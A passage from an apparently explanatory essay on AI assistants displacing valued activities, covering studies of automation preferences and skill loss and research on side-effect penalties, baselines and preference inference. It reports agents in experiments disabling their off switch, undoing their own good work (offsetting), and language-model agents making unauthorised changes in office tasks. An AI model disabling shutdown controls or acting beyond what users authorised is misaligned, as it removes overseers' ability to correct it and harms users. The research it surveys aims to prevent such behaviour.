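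Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was −0.28, which means enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rankings. Experts' ratings of what AI systems can do correlated even more weakly with workers' wish to automate, at 0.17. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for 17.1% of tasks. One of them wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added "No content creation". On the project's website, the Stanford SALT Lab reports that workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks.

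Workers tend to have a stronger wish to automate tasks they see as pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on questions based on anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", such as whether anything important would change if the tasks stopped. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in the wish to automate, on a five-point scale. Workers also thought an AI system would need less of their help with these tasks.

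The ratings can vary widely within one person's job. A nurse in the study found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. An objective that treated "nursing" as one activity would not capture this difference. A useful task can also feel pointless. Ghia and colleagues note that workers may experience compliance work this way even when an organisation needs it. Automating such a task keeps the result and removes only the work nobody wanted to do.

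If AI systems mostly took over work of this kind, there would be little to worry about. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks are likely to be exposed, meaning that current or near-term AI systems could plausibly do them or greatly speed them up. The study appears to draw on the same 202 workers, so it is not independent evidence about their views. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the part of workers to extend the ratings from 171 tasks to 10,131. They then compared 3,179 tasks with high estimated exposure, based on patents, to 2,349 that were less likely to be exposed.

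The exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks depended more on reading emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and supporting social connection. For instance, an art director's first layout is an exposed task, while counselling a student is a less exposed one.

Relying on GPT-4o weakens these results but probably doesn't invalidate them. Its ratings differed from the workers' by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, slightly more than the workers differed from one another. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a systematic bias, such as a stereotype about how much designers love layouts, would not. When the researchers repeated the analysis with human ratings only, six of the seven differences remained, with creativity the exception. The link with happiness and freedom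 is therefore better supported than the link with creativity, though the study counted differences as small as a tenth of a point. Exposure also measures only what AI could do, and people still have to decide whether to use it that way.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) examined 417 occupations in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They found that the jobs most exposed to automation in estimates from 2013 tended to be those with lower satisfaction and meaning, but that this relationship weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023, when jobs such as teaching and therapy looked exposed.

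Different research teams produced the two sets of estimates and measured exposure differently, so part of the change may reflect the measures rather than the technology. Averages for whole jobs also hide which tasks are exposed. If a teacher loves classroom teaching but hates marking, an AI system that does the marking would raise the job's exposure while improving it for the teacher.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

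Surveys record what people expect to miss. Experiments on skill can show a loss that the people affected haven't noticed.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' marks by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

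The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so asking them would have missed the harm. The difference between the two chatbots matters to designers because it shows that the damage came from how the system helped. But the study covers only one school and a few practice sessions, and because the exams came soon afterwards, it can't show whether the students caught up later. GPT-4 also often got the problems wrong, and a more accurate model might make the effect larger or smaller.

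Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They asked 52 people to complete tasks with a Python code library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz right after the tasks, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. Those who asked it to explain ideas tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but people chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more interested in learning. The sample is small, and a quiz after one short session is weak evidence of ability a year later.

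Both experiments studied people who were still learning. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

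A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study compared records from before and after AI was introduced, without randomly assigning doctors to use it. The patients may have differed, and doctors may have been busier in the later period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the system was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

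*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment in which Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub when Italy banned ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers wrote better code once they lost access. They may have been relying on the chatbot too much, or it may have been giving them bad code. The study is weaker evidence than it first appears because it measured the programmers' output, which does not show what they could do.

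Whether losing a skill matters depends on what it was for. Few people miss being able to use a slide rule. If the AI system in a colonoscopy clinic never fails, and doctors find more growths with it than they did alone, patients may be better off even as the doctors' unaided skill declines. A skill is worth protecting if people need it as a backup, if they need it to check the system's work, or if later skills build on it, as much of mathematics builds on algebra. People may also simply enjoy being good at something, which is the only one of these reasons that an objective based on results will never include.

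### Telling relief from removal

A household that stops cooking looks the same from outside whether it has been relieved of a chore or deprived of something it valued. Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to tell the difference, and less useful than other observations, because giving up cooking can change the tastes that the ratings are based on.

| What to observe | Points to welcome relief | Points to harmful removal |
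|---|---|---|
| How people felt about the task before delegating it | It bored or burdened them | They often enjoyed it |
| Which parts they hand over when they can choose | The whole task | Only the tedious parts |
| Where the freed time goes | To things they value more | To things they value less, or nothing they can name |
| What they do when going back is easy | Few go back | Many go back and continue |
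| What happens to others who took part | They lose little | They lose company or a chance to learn |

The fourth row is especially useful if the designer separates a lack of interest from the difficulty of restarting. Suppose the company pauses the assistant for two weeks and hardly anyone cooks. Families may be glad to be rid of cooking, or they may have forgotten how and have an empty fridge. If many start again once they have a simple recipe and the ingredients, the barrier was skill or effort. A change in taste can still hide a loss, so the designer needs an answer to the first row from before the assistant was introduced.

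How people use freed time deserves as much attention as the activity they lost. A family that replaces four evenings of cooking with a weekly walk and a board game still has shared activities, and may well be better off. In Jacobs's survey, 79% of those who worked mainly for pay said that with a guaranteed income and no job they would choose leisure or travel, while 57% of those who valued the work itself said they would turn to volunteering or caring for others. People may not follow these plans, but the answers suggest that many would look for a new source of the value they had lost, though they would need one to be available.

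### Putting the activity into the specification

Once a designer knows that an activity matters, the simplest protection is a minimum. In the earlier example of nine free hours a week, the assistant cut cooking to zero and reduced true value from 5.06 to 4.24. If it must leave a certain amount of cooking in place and can divide the rest between rest and outings, the results are these:

| Minimum hours of cooking | Hours of rest | Hours of outings | True value |
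|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.16 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |

A minimum of one hour prevents about nine-tenths of the fall from 5.06 to 4.24, so the designer can be quite wrong about the ideal amount and still avoid most of the harm. O'Neill and colleagues recommend a similar approach for whole economies, which they call "satisficing". It means meeting several separate thresholds without pushing any goal to the extreme.

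The designer could instead add a reward for each hour that people spend on the activity. This allows trade-offs, but somebody has to choose a value for e, and the hours become another proxy objective. An assistant rewarded for the time people spend in the kitchen could raise its score by suggesting slow recipes or leaving the washing-up to the children. A minimum number of hours creates the same incentive, but only until the assistant reaches it.

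People rarely value every part of an activity equally. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that designers divide creative work into labelled stages, let workers switch AI on or off for each one, and provide a simple way to mark a stage as "I want to do this part myself". They also propose that the software ask for a rough human sketch before it offers suggestions. The study did not test these proposals.

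People can stay in charge of decisions and still lose an activity they value. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish how much of a task the AI system performs, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has the final say. Many of their respondents wanted the system to do most of the work and ask for approval at important points. That protects people from bad decisions, but someone who only approves a menu misses out on the cooking. For an activity with experiential value, the specification has to protect participation as well as the right to approve.

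For the family, it might look like this:

- The assistant orders ingredients, washes up, and peels onions if asked.
- The family cooks on at least two evenings a week, and the assistant does not start dinner on those evenings unless someone asks it to.
- Before taking over anything that two or more people do together, the assistant lists what they would still do together afterwards.
- Reducing the two evenings permanently requires agreement from all four, including the younger child.

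The second rule allows exceptions for evenings when someone is exhausted, but those exceptions could become a habit. The third deals with offers that look good one at a time, and the fourth gives a say to the person who would otherwise never learn to cook.

The same specification would do harm in the other house. A minimum of two evenings would keep one parent cooking while the others went on hovering, and the unanimity rule would let any of them block a change that would relieve that parent. Copying the specification from one home to the next would make cooking compulsory, so the protection has to apply to the people who want to do the activity.

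## Penalising side effects in the objective

The family's four rules protect cooking because somebody realised it needed protection. They don't protect anything that nobody thought of, such as the visits from the neighbour who used to come round on soup nights. A designer could instead subtract a general penalty for change from the assistant's objective, so that the assistant would lose points for disturbing the household even in ways nobody foresaw. Researchers call the formula for such a penalty an impact measure.

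Most of this research uses gridworlds, small simulated maps in which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at every step:

reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The designer compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the two differ, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises the difference.

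The penalty applies to intended changes as well as harmful ones, so the designer relies on the weights to make the agent avoid only the harmful ones. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a vase standing in an agent's way with the eggs in an omelette. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each irreversible change and 1 point for walking round the vase, and gains 50 for making an omelette. It will walk round the vase and break the eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would also save the vase, but it would rule out the omelette.

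### Counting what becomes harder to do

One obvious choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But after a single irreversible change the agent can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking another hundred vases costs nothing extra. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

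R(x; y) = expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best route from x to y takes

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. If it is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90, a state a hundred steps away scores 0.37, and an unreachable one scores 0. The penalty is the average loss in these scores, and gains count as zero.

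Suppose a room holds three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight possible combinations. If we ignore travel time, breaking one vase puts four combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. Each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of auxiliary goals besides the real task. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(a), the total reward it could expect on that goal if it took action a now and pursued the goal from then on. Then

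penalty(a) = sum over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(do nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / (sum over i of Q_i(do nothing))

The division turns the penalty into a fraction of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, and λ sets its weight.

The auxiliary goals don't need to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their small simulated environments. They argue that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designer forgot to specify, because a side effect such as spilled paint in a factory gets in the way of many different goals.

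Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which helps discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. When people are about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch leaves it better able to achieve almost every goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and in the experiments the agents with such a penalty disabled the switch.

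### A bonus for tasks that may come later

Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), several of the same researchers started from the reason side effects matter in the first place, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. Their agent receives its task reward plus a bonus:

bonus = β × sum over tasks i of F(i) × V_i(current state)

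F(i) is the chance that task i comes next, and V_i is higher the faster the agent could complete that task. The agent gets the full bonus when it finishes its current task and a small fraction of it at each earlier step. If the agent has broken the vase, it earns no bonus for a later task of putting flowers in it.

This simple version gives the agent a reason to stop anyone from making future tasks impossible. Once a customer eats a plate of sushi, no later task can involve that sushi, so the agent gains by taking it away from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and count each future task only to the extent that both agents could complete it. In a world without chance events, V_i becomes the smaller of the two agents' values and the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the 2020 method is mostly a better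 justification for that earlier penalty.

The agent avoided every side effect in the tests when its calculations were exact. An agent rewarded for reversibility avoided the vase but failed wherever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting coins that then disappear. Once it had lost that reward, it pushed boxes against walls to reach the coins faster. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest level. A neural network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

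*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to robots that receive one task after another. A planner that accounted for only its current task put a white block on a blue area, then had to move it because the next task needed that area. A planner that also estimated the effort of later tasks put the block elsewhere. This method avoids side effects that make the robot's own later work harder, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid those that don't, such as a family forgetting how to cook because the robot does the cooking.

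### Choosing the baseline

Two conveyor belt tests show how much results depend on the baseline. In the sushi test, a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere in the restaurant. In the vase test, a belt carries a vase towards a drop that will break it, and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. The table gives Krakovna and colleagues' results for relative reachability with discounting.

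| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test | Incentive it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the world when the agent began | The agent takes the dish off the belt | The agent saves the vase | Stopping changes that other people or nature would have made |
| Inaction: the world if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the dish alone | The agent saves the vase, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt | Undoing its own good work |
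| Stepwise inaction: the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent leaves the dish alone | The agent saves the vase and leaves it safe | Ignoring harm that has already become the default |

In the second row, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The objective penalises the agent at every step until the vase is back on the belt, which encourages the agent to undo its own success, a behaviour researchers call offsetting. In the family's home, an assistant with an inaction baseline might arrange a successful weekend away and then fill the following weekend with chores, because the family would have stayed at home without the assistant. An assistant with a starting-state baseline would avoid a penalty by discouraging the older child from leaving for university, because dinners for four would become harder to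 arrange than they were on the first day.

The stepwise baseline passes both tests because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it. But suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even without the agent's latest action, so the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. The agent therefore has to simulate what would follow from each action if it did nothing afterwards. This simulation can greatly change the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, with the discount factor they used, an agent that disables its off switch one step early gets a penalty of 1 without the simulation, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

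Even with simulation, a penalty can fail to make an agent prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. The agent unavoidably incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on an open door is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. They therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted.

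This brings back the problem of offsetting. In 2018 the discounted form of relative reachability failed the conveyor-belt test with that baseline, and the vase test in the 2020 paper has no conveyor belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo the agent's own effects, but we want the agent to do only the first. The difference is that somebody asked for the vase to be saved and nobody asked for an open door, and neither baseline includes that information.

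Turner and colleagues ran five tests, covering boxes, people, off switches, offsetting and interference. The full version of AUP, with a stepwise baseline and simulation, passed all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and offsetting tests. But these agents had perfect models of their tiny worlds and planned nine steps ahead. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

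Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car could therefore spill coffee without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would then have to define a sensible one for every kind of task.

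### Tests in larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more demanding set of test worlds with many possible side effects. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The first agents trained in it did their tasks well but caused large side effects. Because damage can keep growing after an agent has finished, SafeLife keeps the world running and averages its state over later steps, as described in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020).

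*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, NeurIPS 2020) reports how AUP performed on four SafeLife tasks. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced by compressing an agent's observations from random exploration. The side-effect score measured how much the agent had disturbed patterns of green cells that its task reward ignored. The table compares AUP with an ordinary agent with no penalty.

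| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder method, which penalised any difference from the starting state, prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation (AUP) in two of the three tasks without randomness, but the agent earned less reward. In the task with random cells, the agent trained this way usually wandered and earned no reward.

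The results depended heavily on the settings. On the easy building task, the ordinary agent had a side-effect score of 4.25 and a reward of 31.4. AUP with a final λ of 0.1 cut the side-effect score by almost half, to 2.19, while reward fell only to 30.9. Raising λ to 0.5 lowered the side-effect score to 0.99 but also reduced reward to 12.1, and at λ = 5 the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one reduced reward to 0.2, which surprised Turner and colleagues because extra goals had helped in the smaller worlds.

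Most agents were also tested on the same levels they had trained on. When every episode took place in a new level, one setting still reduced side effects by about a fifth with almost no loss of reward, though this improvement was much smaller than the best results in the table.

Few researchers have tried such penalties on language-model agents, although these agents do cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. For instance, an agent asked to forward a colleague's email about a plan might find two with the same subject line and send one without asking which the user meant.

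Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many came from ambiguous requests, where any change made before a clarifying question counted as a violation. Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models' success rates were fairly similar.

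*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested prompts that told agents to confirm before acting, using a smaller set of tasks. The prompts reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. This approach depends on a list of permitted changes for each task, which a general penalty is meant to make unnecessary. The benchmark also counts only what an agent does during the run, so it would detect an assistant that cancelled a family dinner by mistake but not one that made such dinners less common over the following year.

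*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method closer to AUP. It has several evaluators score each action a language-model agent is considering, and penalises the action for scores that differ from those of a cautious default. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance. But somebody has to notice the harm soon enough to make the adjustment.

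### Whose abilities the penalty protects

Relative reachability and AUP, as originally defined, measure what the agent can do. Suppose the home assistant has two auxiliary goals, producing a good dinner and producing one quickly. After it takes over the cooking, it can do both as well as before. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the family has lost its cooking skill and its evenings together.

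The result changes if the same formula measures what the family can do without the assistant. Suppose one score reflects how well the family can cook dinner and the other how easily it can get all four people together in the evening. With λ = 1, the options look like this:

| | Do nothing | Help with preparation | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking dinner unaided | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Getting everyone together | 8 | 8 | 5 |
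| Penalty | 0 | 1/18 | 11/18 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The 18 is the sum of the two scores when the assistant does nothing. Helping is the best option even though taking over earns more task reward. This holds for any weight λ between about 0.54 and 12.6, so the designer has a fair amount of room for error. The assistant takes over if λ is lower and does nothing if it is higher.

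The scores are harder to get right. The family's cooking would fall from 10 to 2 only after months of takeovers, not after one evening. The assistant would need a model of how quickly people lose skills and habits, and someone would have had to choose these two abilities to measure.

### Counting effects on other people

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the same criticism of penalties that cover only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent adds other people's prospects to its objective when it finishes a task:

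final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × expected value to others of the state it leaves behind

The expected value is taken over a probability distribution of value functions, each giving the total reward that a person or another agent could expect from that state onwards. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients".

In one experiment, two agents share a workshop. Each has to make a box, and both need the only key. The agents act at the same time, so this version of the objective adds the other agent's reward directly, with α₁ = 1.

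| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Waits for the other agent to finish first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a tiny weight on the second agent's interests is enough to make the first return it. Raising the weight above 1 only changes which agent has to wait. If the home assistant is in a similar position and loses little by leaving two evenings free for cooking, the designer would not need to know exactly how much those evenings are worth.

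How the designer combines different people's interests matters more. In another example, an agent has to leave a doll for others to play with next. If it maximises the average benefit, it puts the doll near most of them. If it protects whoever would be worst off, it puts the doll closer to the person farthest away. If it only has to avoid making things worse, it leaves the doll where it was. In a third example, an agent that gives great weight to one gardener's interests builds an expensive fence round the garden, which forces somebody else to take a longer path.

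Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain where a realistic distribution over people's value functions would come from, or how to put different people's gains on one scale. The agent may also have a reason never to finish its task, because the penalty for the state it leaves behind applies only when it stops.

A designer who doesn't know what people value could try to protect their ability to bring things about, whatever those things are. Researchers call a mathematical version of this ability empowerment:

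empowerment = the most information that a person's choice of actions can carry about what happens later

In a predictable world, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes they can choose between. A family that can cook eight dinners has 3 bits of empowerment over dinner, and one that can cook only two has 1 bit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues (2020), who rewarded an assistant for increasing its estimate of a human's empowerment. In some cases this worked better than trying to infer the person's goal and help with it.

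Empowerment depends on how many outcomes people can choose between, regardless of which outcomes they are. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) raise this problem for penalties based on the agent's own empowerment, since an agent could destroy one option and replace it with another without a penalty. Likewise, if the family lost the ability to cook eight dinners but could ask the assistant to make any of eight, its empowerment would still be 3 bits. Measuring what the family could do with the assistant switched off would reveal the loss. But a family that makes the same soup together every Sunday has no choice of outcome, so its empowerment over that dinner is zero, however much the family enjoys making it.

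### Objections and replies

A penalty on change discourages good changes too. Suppose the assistant teaches the younger child to cook, and the family's score for cooking unaided rises from 10 to 15. AUP's formula gives this a penalty of 5/18, the same as for a fall from 10 to 5. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising gains can get in the way of desirable change, but penalising only losses brings back the problem with the off switch. A designer could count only losses in what the family can do, but both gains and losses in what the assistant can do. The cooking lessons would then incur no penalty, while disabling the off switch would still be heavily penalised.

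The penalty also depends on values that the designer builds into it. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a different state. If the assistant's description of the home includes the oven's temperature but not who is in the kitchen, the penalty can't register the end of the family's cooking evenings. Turner and colleagues prevented damage using random goals that carried no information about what people wanted, but in their test worlds damage meant blocked paths and trapped boxes, which interfere with almost any goal. Taking over a family's cooking interferes with very few goals, and a clean, empty kitchen might even make most random goals easier for a robot to achieve.

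Part of the reply still holds, because "whatever each person in this house can do unaided" is a much shorter specification than a list of every activity the family might lose, even though it reflects a judgement about what matters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback how much weight to give each state. The designer would then rely on people's ratings again, which may leave out the same things as the original request. The designer could also infer weights from how people have already arranged their surroundings.

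Slow social effects are the most serious problem for penalties meant to prevent second-order harm. Suppose an assistant can either help a family cook dinner or take over the cooking. Each evening it takes over, the family's ability to cook falls by 1%, while helping leaves that ability unchanged. Taking over earns 0.3 more task reward than helping. The stepwise baseline compares taking over with doing nothing that evening, so the assistant receives a penalty of 0.01 and gains 0.3. After a hundred evenings, the penalties total 1, the extra reward totals 30, and the family has 37% of its original ability. The penalty covered every loss, but it was never large enough to make helping score higher than taking over.

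An inaction baseline works better here because the assistant is penalised every evening for the whole gap between this family and one that never had an assistant. The penalty reaches 0.63 by the hundredth evening and adds up to about 37, more than the total reward of 30 from the takeovers. An assistant that planned over the whole period would therefore do better by helping every evening than by taking over every evening. But to calculate the penalty, it must estimate how well this family would be cooking if it had never had an assistant. After a year in which one parent has changed jobs and the older child has taken up evening football, the error in that estimate could easily exceed the assistant's effect.

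## Inferring and asking about preferences nobody stated

A penalty on side effects needs weights, and the family never gave the assistant one for cooking. But their request for more rest and more outings is some evidence of what else they want, and so is the state of their home when the assistant arrives. A designer can have the assistant infer preferences from both, and ask the family when they aren't enough.

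### The situations a designer had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target across open ground. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and discourages walking on grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that maximises the function literally may drive into the lava.

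Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as an observation about what she wants. It assumes that she chose the function because it produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means that the robot treats Alice as a better designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote. If Alice loved robots on the grass, she would probably have written something else, so the robot concludes that this is unlikely. But the training environment contains no lava, so Alice could have written the same function whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

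Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step on dirt, and a lava cell is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10.

| Route | Lava worth +10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dirt cells and one lava cell | 6 | −4 | −14 | −4 |
| Eight dirt cells | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average reward across the possible true reward functions drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible true reward functions and choose the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, which here is the detour.

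They tested this on small grid maps, training the robot on dirt and grass and then adding 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a sensor for each kind of terrain, and did about as well with only raw readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, which can make lava look like familiar terrain.

Now suppose the home assistant's makers gave it the objective "save the household time" and tested it in flats where one person cooks alone and would rather not cook at all. An objective that also protected time people spend together would have produced the same behaviour there, because nobody in those flats cooked with anyone else. The assistant therefore can't infer from its objective whether it should take over a shared dinner, and a cautious version would leave the cooking to the household.

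This kind of caution also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs its set of possible true rewards to include one close to the real reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set need not match the objectives the designer could have written, so it can include values too complicated for her to write down. But the original model treats designers' mistakes as random, although a whole team can easily overlook the same thing.

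### Evidence in the way people live

An unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking round it. A kept garden suggests even more, since it would be overgrown within months if nobody weeded it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. For each possible reward function, the algorithm considers everything a person with those wants might have done before the robot arrived, and adds up the chances that they would have left the world as the robot finds it. It favours the function that makes this state most likely. The robot then maximises

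final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

where λ sets how much weight the instruction gets.

If someone who didn't care about the vase had a 20% chance of breaking it each day, it would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten days. A careful person would almost always leave it intact. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact after ten days should therefore be 90% sure that somebody cares. If the vase stood in a corner where a careless person had only a 1% chance of breaking it each day, finding it intact after ten days would raise the figure to just 53%.

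The algorithm failed in this way in one test, where Alice's route had never passed near the vase, so the robot learned almost nothing about it and broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

In other tests, the algorithm inferred preferences that side-effect penalties miss. One room held a toy train that stopped unless somebody replaced its battery. An agent with a relative reachability penalty was penalised for using up a battery, so it let the train stop when its task reward didn't mention the train. The robot that used Shah and colleagues' algorithm found the train running and one battery missing, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered another battery. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the missing battery fitted both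 explanations almost equally well.

The family's cooking is ambiguous in the same way. They cook together most evenings, which fits a family that values cooking, but they also have to eat. If families that value cooking and families that cook only from necessity would both cook on 95% of evenings, a year of observations would not change the odds. Who is in the kitchen is more informative. Suppose all four people usually cook together in 60% of families that value it and in 10% of those that cook only from necessity. An assistant that started with even odds and found that all four usually cook together should be 86% sure that the family values it. Slow recipes on free evenings and cooking when there are leftovers in the fridge would be further evidence.

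In Shah and colleagues' experiments, assuming a longer history strengthened the evidence about what to leave alone, because an intact vase had survived for longer, but weakened the evidence about what Alice actively wanted. If she had picked only two apples in a hundred steps, she couldn't have cared much about apples. By the same logic, a family's one baking day a year would look unimportant, even though they may love it partly because it is rare.

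People can also come to want what they already have. Marklund and colleagues list evolution among the reasons the world's present state matches human preferences. They use Shah and colleagues' example of oxygen, which people need although nobody chose how much of it the air contains. Similarly, the family may enjoy cooking because they have always done it. Their habit would then be good evidence of what they want now, but weak evidence of what they would want after a year without cooking.

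Shah and colleagues gave their robot hand-picked features and complete knowledge of how its small worlds worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with learned models and could reproduce a specific skill in a simulated robot from a single snapshot. A household is much harder to model. Better models also won't remove the conflict between the inferred reward, which usually favours leaving things as they are, and the family's request for a change. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell the person about the conflict and ask.

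### When a question is worth asking

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent leaves the last group alone unless the user says it may change them. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch across an office. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes require it to move boxes that may hold something fragile.

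Asking about every object would be "unbearably tedious", so the robot first discards any object that its best plan would leave alone whatever the user answered. It may then ask one query about a limited number of the remaining objects. For each possible query, it calculates

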